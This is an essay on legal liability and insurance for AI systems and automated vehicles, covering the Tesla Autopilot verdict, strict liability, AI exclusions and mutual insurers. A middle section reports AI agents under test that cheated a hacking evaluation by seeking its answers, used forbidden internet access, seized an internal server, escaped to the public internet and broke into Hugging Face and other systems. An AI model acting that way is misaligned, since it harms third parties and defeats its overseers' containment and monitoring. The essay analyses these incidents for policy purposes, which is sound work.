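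Tesla could remain liable and still pay much less. Florida caps punitive damages at three times compensation, and the parties disagree about whether to count only Tesla's share of the compensation or the full amount. Counting only Tesla's share would reduce punitive damages to $127.7 million and the total to $170.3 million. Judge Bloom used the full $129 million, which allows up to $387 million in punitive damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects that, on her reading, a company 1% responsible for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation but up to $3 million in punitive damages.

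The Chamber also argues that the missing features weren't industry custom in 2019, that automatic braking can cause collisions when a car brakes for a hazard that isn't there, and that Tesla might have avoided the lawsuit by offering no driver assistance at all. The point about braking is fair, since any new dangers a precaution creates must be weighed along with its price. It is much less persuasive against geofencing, which would only have enforced a limit in Tesla's manual. Custom matters under Florida's consumer-expectation test because it shapes what buyers expect, but under *The T.J. Hooper* following custom wouldn't have excused a careless omission.

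### What other developers can learn from a verdict

A verdict doesn't include a risk threshold. The Tesla jurors didn't publish their reasons or say how many crashes would have been acceptable, so another carmaker can't tell whether geofencing alone would have satisfied them. The crash happened in 2019, and the appeal is still undecided more than seven years later. Developers have replaced their software many times since the crash.

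Cases that reach a verdict are also unusual. Tesla settled a suit over another fatal crash just before trial, for an undisclosed sum. It won two Autopilot trials in California in 2023, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Finds Evidence That Tesla, Musk Knew About Autopilot Defect* (2023). It turned down a $60 million settlement before the Benavides trial, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025). If it had accepted, other developers would probably have learned much less about how a jury would view the design. The one large award is poor evidence of what a typical crash costs a company, because Tesla has quietly settled many other cases and won several.

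Jurors also judge the risk after learning the harm happened. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, gave people the same evidence about a city's flood risk. About a quarter of those deciding in advance thought a precaution worthwhile, but more than half of those who knew the flood had happened found the city negligent for skipping it. Warning people about hindsight made no significant difference. In the robot example, if each death is valued at $5 million, the second brake prevents a loss of $1 million a year and isn't worth its cost. A juror who doubled the estimate of lives saved would put the prevented loss at $2 million a year and find the company negligent.

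To limit this effect, Florida law requires jurors to judge a design by the knowledge available when the manufacturer made the product. A developer can help itself by keeping dated records of its risk estimate, its threshold and the precautions it rejected. Such records won't excuse a bad decision, but without them jurors have to use emails and advertisements to work out what the company knew.

Opaque systems can also make valid claims fail. One of the plaintiffs' experts in the Tesla case couldn't say whether the emergency braking had failed on its own or Autopilot had suppressed it. The plaintiffs could still win because they also challenged design choices that anyone could see, such as where Autopilot would switch on. A pedestrian hit by a robotaxi on an approved street may have no such choice to challenge. Some plaintiffs can rely on a presumption that the product was defective. *Product-Defect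 Presumption Lives On* (Rabb, 2026) reports that this presumption survived in Florida when an appeals court upheld a $103 million award against Ford over a Mustang that exploded.

How hard it is to prove a claim can determine whether liability makes a precaution worth buying. If every family won $59 million, the company would owe $23.6 million a year for the one-brake fleet's 0.4 deaths and would pay for the second brake. If only one family in twenty won, it would owe about $1.2 million a year, and leaving the second brake off would be cheaper. The EU's rules on disclosure and presumptions could therefore make companies more careful by helping more families win.

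## Whether developers should pay for harm without fault

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. A victim doesn't have to show that better training or a second brake would have prevented the harm, but still has to prove that the company's system caused it. The case for holding AI developers to this rule became much more concrete in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

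### How the break-in came to light

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. To see their full ability, as OpenAI (2026) explained in its first statement, it had reduced their usual refusals to do such work. The agents tried to cheat by finding the answers to the test, and inferred that Hugging Face might have them. OpenAI's later technical report gives these dates:

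| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using internet access it isn't allowed |
| 27 June | An alert reveals agents probing OpenAI's research network, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal server, and takes it offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
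| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A new alert prompts OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects them to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public |

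Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion and knew an AI agent was responsible, but didn't know which model the agent used. In its first statement, OpenAI credited its own security team with discovering the suspicious activity internally. The team did discover the activity on OpenAI's own network, but only six days after the break-in ended.

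The agents ran code on 41 of the workers behind Hugging Face's live dataset service, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and some internal data. They also got into four accounts on four other services. OpenAI ended the test and shut down the research prototype responsible for most of the activity, but found another version still in use on 29 July. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings and asked METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, to assess the models' behaviour.

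Other incidents soon came to light. OpenAI's agents also broke into a nonpublic Australian government Medicare portal, according to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, which puts the number of agents in the Hugging Face breach at 700. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, and Google disclosed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies.

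Hugging Face would have a fair negligence case against OpenAI. OpenAI's staff let the June test continue after tracing the alert to it. OpenAI also found afterwards that the automated review it uses in its products would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions, so it already had a precaution that might have worked. It could reply that it had blocked the route the agents used in June, and that in July they found a different, previously unknown flaw. It has conceded only that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Experts could disagree for a long time about what a careful laboratory would have done.

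A product-defect claim would be harder, because OpenAI never sold the prototype. The EU's new product liability rules wouldn't help, because they exclude unreleased products and claims by companies. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that incidents with AI agents have renewed calls for such a law, partly because it is unclear who is responsible for harm caused during testing.

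### Whether advanced AI is abnormally dangerous

American courts already apply strict liability to a few activities, such as blasting with dynamite, that can hurt people even when everyone is careful. Lawyers call these activities abnormally dangerous or ultrahazardous. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argues that advanced AI belongs among them. Models are getting better at breaking into computer systems, and their safeguards are bound to be imperfect, so some danger to other people's systems remains whatever precautions a developer takes. Under strict liability, jurors would not have to decide what reasonable care means in a new field, and AI companies could not pass the cost of their accidents on to others.

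The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, lists six factors for courts to weigh when deciding whether an activity is dangerous enough to carry liability without fault. The result depends a lot on how a court defines the activity.

| Factor | Testing a model's hacking ability with safeguards reduced | Ordinary use of a released model |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of some harm | Three developers have disclosed break-ins | Low for most tasks |
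| Harm likely to be great | Limited so far, but could be severe at a hospital | Usually small |
| Reasonable care can't remove the risk | Disputed | Safeguards remove much of it |
| Not in common use | Only a few organisations do it | Common in offices and homes |
| Unsuitable place | Worse on a network with a route to the internet | Seldom relevant |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | Doubtful, since tests show which safeguards a model needs | Doubtful |

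The best reply to Porcaro's broad version of the argument is that advanced AI is in common use. Driving kills far more people than blasting does, but courts apply negligence to drivers because driving is part of ordinary life. People now use large models for routine office work, so a court would probably refuse to call all advanced AI abnormally dangerous. It could still apply that label to testing hundreds of agents on break-ins with their safeguards reduced, which is much rarer.

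The question of reasonable care is harder to decide. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a tank car at a rail yard near Chicago, and the railroad sued the chemical's manufacturer for almost $1 million in clean-up costs. Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the manufacturer strictly liable because careful maintenance and handling could have prevented the leak, so negligence law was enough to deal with it. OpenAI could rely on this case, but arguing that better monitoring would have stopped the agents would weaken its defence to a negligence claim.

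The social value of AI is a weaker argument against strict liability than it seems, because strict liability doesn't ban anything. Blasting is valuable too, and construction companies still do it even though they have to pay for the windows they break. If a safety test is worth more than the damage it occasionally causes, the developer can compensate the victims and still run it. The more recent Restatement (Third) leaves social value out of its rule.

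One question in deciding whether developers should pay for harm without fault is whether a highly significant risk would remain even if everyone, including the potential victims, took reasonable care. This matters because the agents used credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, together with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. If developers always paid in full, other companies would have less reason to protect themselves. Many states already address this by reducing compensation when victims are partly at fault. A court could reduce compensation for a company that ignored a known flaw and still hold liable the developer whose agents exploited it. If nobody had known about the flaw, there would be little reason to blame the victim.

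The biggest obstacle is probably that this part of the law has traditionally dealt with physical injury and property damage, as Porcaro concedes. Stolen data and the cost of an investigation may not qualify. A court might extend the rule if an agent disabled a hospital's equipment and a patient died, but it would have to stretch the rule much further to cover what happened at Hugging Face. State legislatures could fill this gap.

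### How strict liability changes a company's choices

The economist Steven Shavell compared the two rules in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Either rule can give the delivery-robot company a reason to fit its second brake. Under negligence, a court has to work out that a careful company would have fitted it, as in Judge Hand's formula. Under strict liability, the company does that calculation itself. If it owes $10 million for every death, the brake saves it $2 million a year in compensation and costs $1.5 million, so it buys the brake.

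The court then doesn't have to judge the precaution, but it still has to set the right compensation, because at $2 million per death the company would leave the brake off.

Leaving the choice to the company is useful because it knows its own system best. Suppose its engineers realise that slowing the robots near schools would prevent 0.05 deaths a year and cost $100,000. A victim's lawyer might never think of this precaution, so a company liable only for negligence could ignore it. A strictly liable company would slow the robots, because doing so would save $500,000 a year in compensation.

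Strict liability also makes a company consider how much of a dangerous activity to do. With two brakes, the robot company has taken reasonable care and owes nothing in negligence for the 0.2 deaths a year that remain. Suppose doubling the fleet would earn it another $1.2 million a year after its usual costs and cause another 0.2 deaths a year. The company would expand under negligence but not under strict liability, because the extra deaths would then cost it $2 million a year.

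In a negligence case over an AI test, a court would mostly look at how OpenAI contained and monitored its agents, and would seldom ask whether the company needed so many agents or such long tests. If OpenAI had to pay for every break-in, even when it had been careful, it would have a reason to ask that itself.

The argument about expansion depends on other delivery services also paying for the harm they cause. The human couriers cause 0.3 deaths a year, but their employer has to pay only when a courier was careless. If couriers were careless in half of those deaths, the employer would owe $1.5 million a year, while a strictly liable fleet with two brakes would owe $2 million for causing fewer deaths. The rule could then keep the more dangerous service in business. To avoid this, a legislature could apply strict liability to couriers' vans as well, or make the robot company pay only for deaths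 beyond the number the couriers would have caused.

Strict liability also doesn't set an upper limit on risk. A profitable company could pay for every death and keep operating, even if most of the victims were blind or disabled residents whose individual risk was far above what the council considered tolerable. Compensating those residents is fairer than leaving them with the loss, but they would surely rather avoid the accident.

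### When the company can't pay

This assumes that the company can pay. If it has $5 million in assets, a death costs it at most $5 million, whatever a court awards. The second brake prevents 0.2 deaths a year, so it saves the company $1 million. The brake costs $1.5 million, so the company doesn't fit it. A company needs at least $7.5 million in assets before the brake is worth buying.

Negligence can work better for a company like this. Suppose courts would consider it careless to use only one brake and would make the company pay for every death that occurred while it did. With $5 million in assets, the company would expect to lose $2 million a year without the second brake (0.4 × $5 million) and nothing with it, so it would spend the $1.5 million to add it. But the second brake would have prevented only half of those deaths. If courts made the company pay only for that half, its expected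 loss would fall to $1 million and it would again leave the second brake off.

A parent company can also deliberately leave little for victims to claim by putting the robots in a small subsidiary and regularly moving the profits out. Courts sometimes make the parent pay, but usually only after serious abuse of the corporate structure.

If a developer can't pay, the law could let victims claim from other companies involved. The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill from 2025, would allow strict liability claims against developers. According to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), a company that uses the system could ask a court to dismiss the claim against it if the developer was available and solvent. If the developer was bankrupt, the victim could keep pursuing the company that used the system, provided that company was also liable.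 A delivery company would then have a reason to check that its robot supplier could pay for an accident.

### Harms larger than any company

No company has enough assets to pay for the harm from the worst catastrophes. In the invented example of an AI model that helps attackers, the model causes an extra 0.012 successful attacks a year, each killing 1,000 people. At $10 million per death, one attack causes $10 billion in harm, so the expected harm is $120 million a year. A developer with $2 billion in assets can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $24 million a year, and liability gives it no reason to spend more than $24 million a year on safeguards.

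If each attack killed 10,000 people instead, the expected harm would rise to $1.2 billion a year, but the developer's expected loss would still be $24 million. As the potential catastrophe gets larger, liability therefore gives the developer a smaller share of the incentive it should have. Liability would provide no incentive to prevent a catastrophe that left no working courts. The calculation also assumes that victims can trace an attack to the model, which may be hard if attackers hide the tools they used.

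In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil suggests that courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that the developer also risked a disaster too large to compensate. For example, if one $100 billion disaster was expected for every hundred smaller accidents of some kind, a court could add $1 billion to the damages for each smaller accident. The developer would then pay for the risk of a disaster before one happened, while it still had money.

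The Hugging Face break-in is the kind of case Weil has in mind, because the damage was limited but similar agents could do much worse elsewhere. But the ratio of one to a hundred is hard to verify, because researchers have no record of such disasters. If the true ratio were one to ten thousand, the court would charge a hundred times too much. American courts also normally reserve punitive damages for serious misconduct, so a careful developer would avoid them unless the law changed.

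Legislators could require developers to carry insurance, but insurers, like developers, can run out of money. For harms too large for anyone to pay for, a regulator needs the power to enforce a risk threshold before release and during internal tests. Strict liability would still be useful for smaller accidents, which are likely to be more common and can reveal weaknesses that a regulator missed.

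### Liability bills in Congress

*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules as a way of keeping AI safe, but that experts say existing American law may not cover agents that go rogue. Members of Congress have therefore proposed several new liability laws. The Republican senator Josh Hawley broke with much of his party by calling for AI regulation at a hearing, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy then introduced a bill that would make both the developers and the operators of AI agents liable for hacking, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026). The bill includes both criminal and civil liability.

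On 7 October the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would clarify when developers are liable for harm that their agents cause. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. This would help people such as the owners of the four accounts that OpenAI's agents entered, who may never have dealt with OpenAI. But making it easier to sue doesn't necessarily make developers strictly liable, because a law can establish that they owe third parties a duty of care and still let a careful developer win.

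The SAFE AI Act goes further. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December. Hashim and colleagues call its liability provisions ambitious and report that developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The Hugging Face break-in fits that description well. When announcing the outline, sponsor Sara Jacobs complained of models that break out of test environments and hack other companies (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

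People could disagree about whose intentions the word "unintended" refers to. If a criminal tells a model to break into a bank and it does, the criminal intended the break-in and the developer did not. A clause based on the developer's intentions would cover this case. If the user's intentions counted instead, the bank could claim only against the criminal, who probably can't pay.

The bill would also create civil penalties, which a regulator can impose when a developer breaks the rules, even if nobody has been hurt. This makes them better suited to rare catastrophes than compensation, which victims can claim only after they have been harmed. Jacobs describes the bill as a minimum that states could exceed, so a state could still add strict liability.

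### Who pays for an open-weight model

These proposals are hardest to apply to open-weight models. As Khawam explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), a developer loses control of a model's weights once it publishes them. It can't monitor how people use their copies, cut off a dangerous user or update everyone's copy. In *Supporting Openness & Safety* (2026), Slater objects that AI bills often assume that one company develops a product, distributes it and controls what happens next.

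Strict liability could therefore stop developers from publishing weights. A developer that gives its model away can't cover expected compensation by raising the price, as one that sells access can. The public would then lose some benefits. Slater cites a letter in which Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations argued that open-weight models widen access, strengthen competition and contribute to security. Several of the signatories profit from these models, but security researchers and smaller companies also benefit from models they can inspect and run themselves.

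The dynamite analogy is also an argument against strict liability for these developers. Courts hold the company that does the blasting strictly liable, but usually not the company that made the dynamite. American courts have also mostly refused to hold gun manufacturers strictly liable. OpenAI built the agents and also ran them, so its position in July was like the blasting company's. A developer is more like the dynamite manufacturer when it publishes a model and a stranger downloads and runs it.

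On the other side, the developer chooses to publish the weights, knowing that it can't take the model back. If it paid nothing for later harm, it would have no financial reason to hold back a model that was unusually good at helping attackers. Strict liability would make it weigh this risk before publishing, while it can still decide not to.

As a compromise, a model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless a third party had "substantially altered" the model. It would also allow joint and several liability among the companies that supply and use the model, so that a victim could collect the full compensation from any liable company. In the Tesla Autopilot case, such a rule could have made Tesla pay all $129 million in compensation instead of a third.

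Much depends on what counts as a substantial alteration. If removing a model's safeguards ended the developer's liability, the developer would owe nothing in many of the most serious cases, and the person who altered the model would often have too little money to compensate the victims. If the developer remained liable, it would have to pay for crimes it could not stop after publishing the model.

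A reasonable division would make the developer strictly liable for harm that an unaltered model causes without anyone directing it to. For altered models, the developer would pay only if it had been careless to publish the weights, for example because its own tests had shown that users could easily remove the safeguards and get serious help with an attack. Companies that only host copies would also need protection from joint liability. Otherwise Hugging Face, the victim of the July incident, might have to pay for an attack by another company's model because the attacker had downloaded the model from Hugging Face's site.

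## What insurers and customers demand

A company that may have to pay for deaths will usually want insurance, and an insurer decides which risks to cover and at what price. Suppose courts make the delivery-robot company pay $10 million for every death. Its expected claims are $4 million a year with one brake and $2 million with two. If an insurer charges 1.5 times expected claims, to cover its costs and make a profit, the annual premium is $6 million with one brake and $3 million with two. The second brake saves the company $3 million a year in premiums and costs $1.5 million, so the company buys it.

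That works only if the insurer knows about the brake and adjusts the premium for it. If the insurer charges a flat $6 million, the brake saves the company nothing, because the insurer pays the claims. People take less care when someone else bears the loss, which economists call moral hazard. The table shows what the company pays each year under different terms, not counting the cost of the brake.

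| Terms | One brake | Two brakes | Saving | Does the company fit the brake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance, and enough assets to pay | $4 million | $2 million | $2 million | Yes |
| Premium of 1.5 times expected claims | $6 million | $3 million | $3 million | Yes |
| Flat premium | $6 million | $6 million | None | No |
| 10% discount for the brake | $6 million | $5.4 million | $0.6 million | No |
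| Flat premium, company pays the first $1 million per death | $5.8 million | $5.6 million | $0.2 million | No |
| Brake is a condition of cover | No cover | $3 million | | Yes, if it needs cover |

An insurer can require the second brake even if it can't estimate how many deaths the brake prevents, which makes the brake compulsory for any company that needs insurance. Refusing cover can work like a ban. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, Gregory Allen gives the example of oil tankers, which need liability insurance to dock at nearly all major terminals. When the United States and its allies cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude in 2012, Iran's exports fell sharply. But refusal has less effect on a company rich enough to pay its own claims.

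An insurer can earn more from riskier customers. If it charges 1.5 times claims, it keeps $2 million a year from the one-brake fleet and $1 million from the safer two-brake fleet. Competition still gives it a reason to offer the discount, since a rival could win the two-brake fleet with a lower price. Once the insurer has fixed the premium, every death prevented saves it $10 million.

Insurers also care about payouts, which can differ a lot from harm. If only one family in twenty won its case, the brake would save just $150,000 a year in premiums. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes how some lawyers provided by cyber insurers stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This reduced the insurer's liability but made it harder for the company to prevent the next attack.

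### AI exclusions in ordinary policies

Most general liability policies, which pay when a business injures someone or damages their property, have covered AI by default because nothing in them excluded it. Lawyers call this "silent AI", and insurers are starting to end it, according to Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?* In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, lists what each one removes:

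- **CG 40 47:** bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation
- **CG 40 48:** personal and advertising injury only
- **CG 35 08:** bodily injury and property damage under the part of a policy that covers products and completed work

CG 40 47 defines generative AI as a system that learns from data and can create content, including text, images and code. A software agent that writes code meets this definition. The delivery robots might not if their software only recognises obstacles and chooses a path, but the insurer would have a better argument that they do if the same model also wrote messages to customers.

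The insurer W.R. Berkley has proposed much broader wording, which bars claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. If a cracked brake disc caused a robot to kill someone, the company could lose its cover merely because the family's lawyer also blamed the software. The family would then be suing a company with less money to pay them.

CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers have filed to use AI exclusions, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. Filing gives an insurer the option to exclude AI, and AIG says it has no current plans to do so. But *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative-AI exclusions in force in August, with no replacement cover from insurers on the regulated standard market. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that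 by November exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most policyholders hadn't checked theirs.

Insurers are doing this although they have received few claims. One reason is that a single faulty model could cause thousands of losses at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million because of AI. Expected claims are $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, $20 million covers the claims in more than 99% of years. If all the customers use the same model, and it fails for all of them or none, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $1 billion. Expected claims are still $10 million, but the insurer needs fifty times as much capital.

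The other reason is that insurers seldom know which models their customers use or what those models do. CSIS cites a survey by the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the London market. Respondents relied mostly on opinion because they had little data.

The insurance broker Marsh opposes broad AI exclusions. Its chief executive, John Doyle, warned that they could create "real confusion and uncertainty", as Saini (2026) reported in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. His colleague Nick Studer argued that AI will often be impossible to separate from the other causes of a loss. Marsh has a financial interest because brokers make money by arranging cover, but Studer's argument is sound. A court applying an AI exclusion to a robot crash might have to resolve the same expert dispute over causes that makes product cases so slow.

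Insurance policies may soon include exclusions specifically for AI agents. The Insurance Services Office confirmed in July that it was drafting some, eleven days before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in. Existing cyber policies might not cover such an incident either. If a policy covers the acts of a "user" and defines a user as an employee or contractor, it may not cover an agent's actions.

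### Specialist cover and AIUC-1

Some insurers now sell cover specifically for AI. Of these products, Munich Re's aiSure comes closest to a risk threshold. The insurer and the customer agree on a target accuracy or error rate for a system, and the policy pays if the system does worse. For the delivery robots, they might agree on how often the cameras must detect a pedestrian. Missing the target triggers a payment but doesn't by itself take the robots off the street.

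The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, insures only customers certified to AIUC-1, a standard for the safety and reliability of AI agents. Outside evaluators check compliance every quarter, which suits agents well because developers change them often. The voice-AI company ElevenLabs became a named policyholder in February 2026.

AIUC has to deal with the claims if certified agents are unsafe, so it has a stronger financial reason to care about their safety than an auditor who only collects a fee. But AIUC also gains when more companies pass, and buyers can't tell from a certificate how many failures to expect. Claims records for certified and uncertified agents would be much better evidence of whether the standard works.

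Insurers offer limited cover. AIUC covers up to $50 million per customer and its competitor Armilla up to $25 million. At $10 million per death, $50 million would pay for five deaths, which is more than the one-brake fleet is expected to cause in ten years but only 0.5% of the deaths in the hypothetical AI-assisted attack that kills 1,000 people. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, while Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case.

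### Four measures to make AI insurable

CSIS argues that insurers are now regulating American AI by withdrawing coverage, and that better information would let them set conditions instead. Allen proposes four measures.

An AI incident database would help insurers estimate how often losses occur and how large they are. Companies would voluntarily report routine AI failures to NIST, the federal standards institute, and a law would require reports of severe ones in healthcare and critical infrastructure. Aviation has a similar system, in which pilots report near misses in return for anonymity and some protection from penalties.

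A working group of state insurance regulators would recommend how broad AI exclusions should be and identify what businesses can no longer insure. The regulators would also set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each type of policy covers AI, as Lloyd's of London did for cyber risk from 2019. The deadline would probably lead some insurers to add exclusions, but businesses would learn about them before an accident.

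Under a federal backstop, insurers would pay the first part of a catastrophic loss, an industry fund the next and the government the rest. One industry proposal sets the first layer at about $500 million and the fund in the low tens of billions. With a $20 billion fund, a $30 billion disaster would cost taxpayers $9.5 billion.

**Licensed verifiers** would resemble the licensed private regulators Hadfield and Clark proposed, and passing their checks would bring some legal benefit. Connecticut has enacted a pilot that will license up to five verifiers from July 2027. Courts there will give a system's verified status some weight as evidence.

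The first two measures are cheap and would be useful even if insurers turned out to be poor regulators. The backstop is riskier, because if the government pays for the largest losses, everyone has less reason to prevent them. Allen recommends preparing the backstop but not introducing it until loss data exist. The law would also have to define an AI catastrophe precisely. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, Merck and its insurers spent years in court over whether a war exclusion applied to a loss of about $1.4 billion.

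The case for licensed verifiers needs particular care because Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea, funded Allen's research. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who proposed punitive damages for near-disasters, objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks once shopped among credit-rating agencies. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* sets out his alternative of requiring developers to carry liability insurance, so that the insurer judging the risk also pays for mistakes. He models this on car insurance, where insurers fund IIHS, the institute that independently checked Waymo's crash record.

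Allen replies that states would license the verifiers and forbid their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. A developer could still pick the most lenient licensed verifier unless verifiers were assigned at random, as in the Gujarat experiment.

### A mutual insurer for frontier developers

Trout, who works for AIUC but did the underlying research before joining it, recommends that frontier developers insure one another through a mutual, a nonprofit insurer owned by its policyholders. Each developer would pay a premium based on its activity and how risky it was. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, by Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist (2026), adds that the mutual would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research.

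Part of the argument for a mutual insurer is that one developer's safety research also benefits its competitors. Suppose a monitoring tool costs $50 million to develop and would save each of five developers $20 million in expected losses. No developer would pay for it alone, but a mutual covering all five would save $100 million in expected losses. Developers also share a reputation, and an AI accident as notorious as Three Mile Island could turn the public against all of them. Ordinary insurers won't cover catastrophes on this scale, and developers have too few assets to pay for them.

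Without a mutual, a large developer may set up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its own parent. A captive can help the parent set aside money for losses, but it is a poor check on safety because the parent controls it. In a mutual, competitors would have their own money at stake when a member wanted to test AI hacking agents with weak containment.

The precedent is American nuclear power. In 1957 the Price-Anderson Act combined private insurance with a federal backstop, because insurers wouldn't cover reactors on their own. Several institutions now share the job:

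- American Nuclear Insurers pools capital from many insurance companies to cover claims against reactor operators, and its engineers work on preventing losses.
- Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited is a mutual that covers other nuclear risks.
- The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the industry's own body for peer review, in which experienced people from other plants examine how an operator runs its reactors.

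Nuclear operators have a strong reason to take peer review seriously, because after a major accident at one plant, every operator can owe an extra premium. Reddy explains in a newsletter on AI and insurance that INPO emerged partly because operators realised they might have to pay for one another's negligence.

Trout reports that serious incidents at American nuclear plants have fallen more than tenfold, but federal regulators were inspecting the same plants throughout, so insurers can't take all the credit. Insurers also estimated the risk well with little data. By the 1970s they put serious incidents at about one per 400 reactor-years, which proved to be the right order of magnitude, while a government report estimated one per 20,000. For a hundred reactors, the insurers' estimate meant an incident every four years and the government's meant one every 200 years.

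The comparison with AI is also weaker because reactors stand in known places and an accident at one doesn't make the others fail. A flaw in a popular model could affect thousands of businesses on the same day. This is a serious problem for insuring those businesses, but less so for a mutual of developers, which would have only a few members, each controlling the models it hosts. A bigger difficulty is that five developers contributing $2 billion each could just about pay for one $10 billion attack, and would then have nothing left for the next.

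The members might also agree on weak standards to keep their premiums low, or use strict ones to burden smaller rivals. Trout expects the mutual to be independent enough because no single member would control its board, but that doesn't help if all the members want the same lax rule. He suggests that if developers don't form a mutual, the government should require catastrophe cover and organise a pool of insurers to provide it. A regulator could also set minimum standards for a voluntary mutual and let the mutual add its own requirements.

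### Estimating losses from imagined disasters

A mutual would still need to know what a catastrophe might cost. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose copying an exercise that the US Treasury runs for terrorism. Each year officials describe a hypothetical attack, and insurers estimate their losses from it. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists explode a fuel-laden cargo plane over data centres in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider with malware at about the same time. Insurers work out the total damage and how much they and the government would each pay.

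All but small insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% respond. Running the whole terrorism insurance programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year. An AI version might describe a model that disables hospital software across several states. Even a rough estimate could reveal that many hospitals had no backup, or that one insurer would go bankrupt.

The exercise helps insurers estimate severity, but they also need a probability to set a premium. Even if they all agreed that the hypothetical attack would cost $10 billion, the expected annual loss would be $120 million if the AI model caused 0.012 such attacks a year, and $12 million if it caused 0.0012. Carpenter and colleagues expect underwriting to make speculation about catastrophes more disciplined, but estimating the loss from an assumed attack does little to show whether the attack is plausible.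 They are right that the estimates can still prompt useful precautions.

Their proposal covers only the exercise, not the federal guarantee behind terrorism insurance. That guarantee would suit software failures poorly. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) told the Treasury that Congress didn't design the guarantee for cyber risk, and that terrorism probably accounts for only a fraction of the cyber losses companies want to insure. It recommends a separate federal programme.

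### Whether insurers make anyone safer

The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz doubt that insurers usually reduce risk below what it would be without insurance. In their view, most of what insurers do to encourage care only limits the moral hazard that insurance creates. For example, if a flat premium removes the robot company's reason to fit the brake, an insurer that then requires the brake only restores the care the company would have taken without insurance.

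The result is different for a company with only $5 million in assets. It would leave the brake off if it were uninsured, but would install it if the law made it buy full insurance at an accurate price. Trout likewise argues that insurance can reduce harm where companies otherwise have too little reason to be careful. Frontier developers have too little reason to guard against catastrophic harm, but they are also the companies insurers least want to cover. Abraham and Schwarcz's doubts are therefore hard to answer without a legal requirement to insure or a mutual insurer.

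Cyber insurance is the best test so far, and its record is mixed. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, published by the OECD's AI observatory, praises cyber insurers for asking applicants about their safeguards and charging less for good ones. But applicants' answers are weak evidence if nobody checks them, and Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in 2025 that these insurers had competed on price and breadth of cover, enforced their security requirements inconsistently, and arguably helped finance ransomware by reimbursing ransoms.

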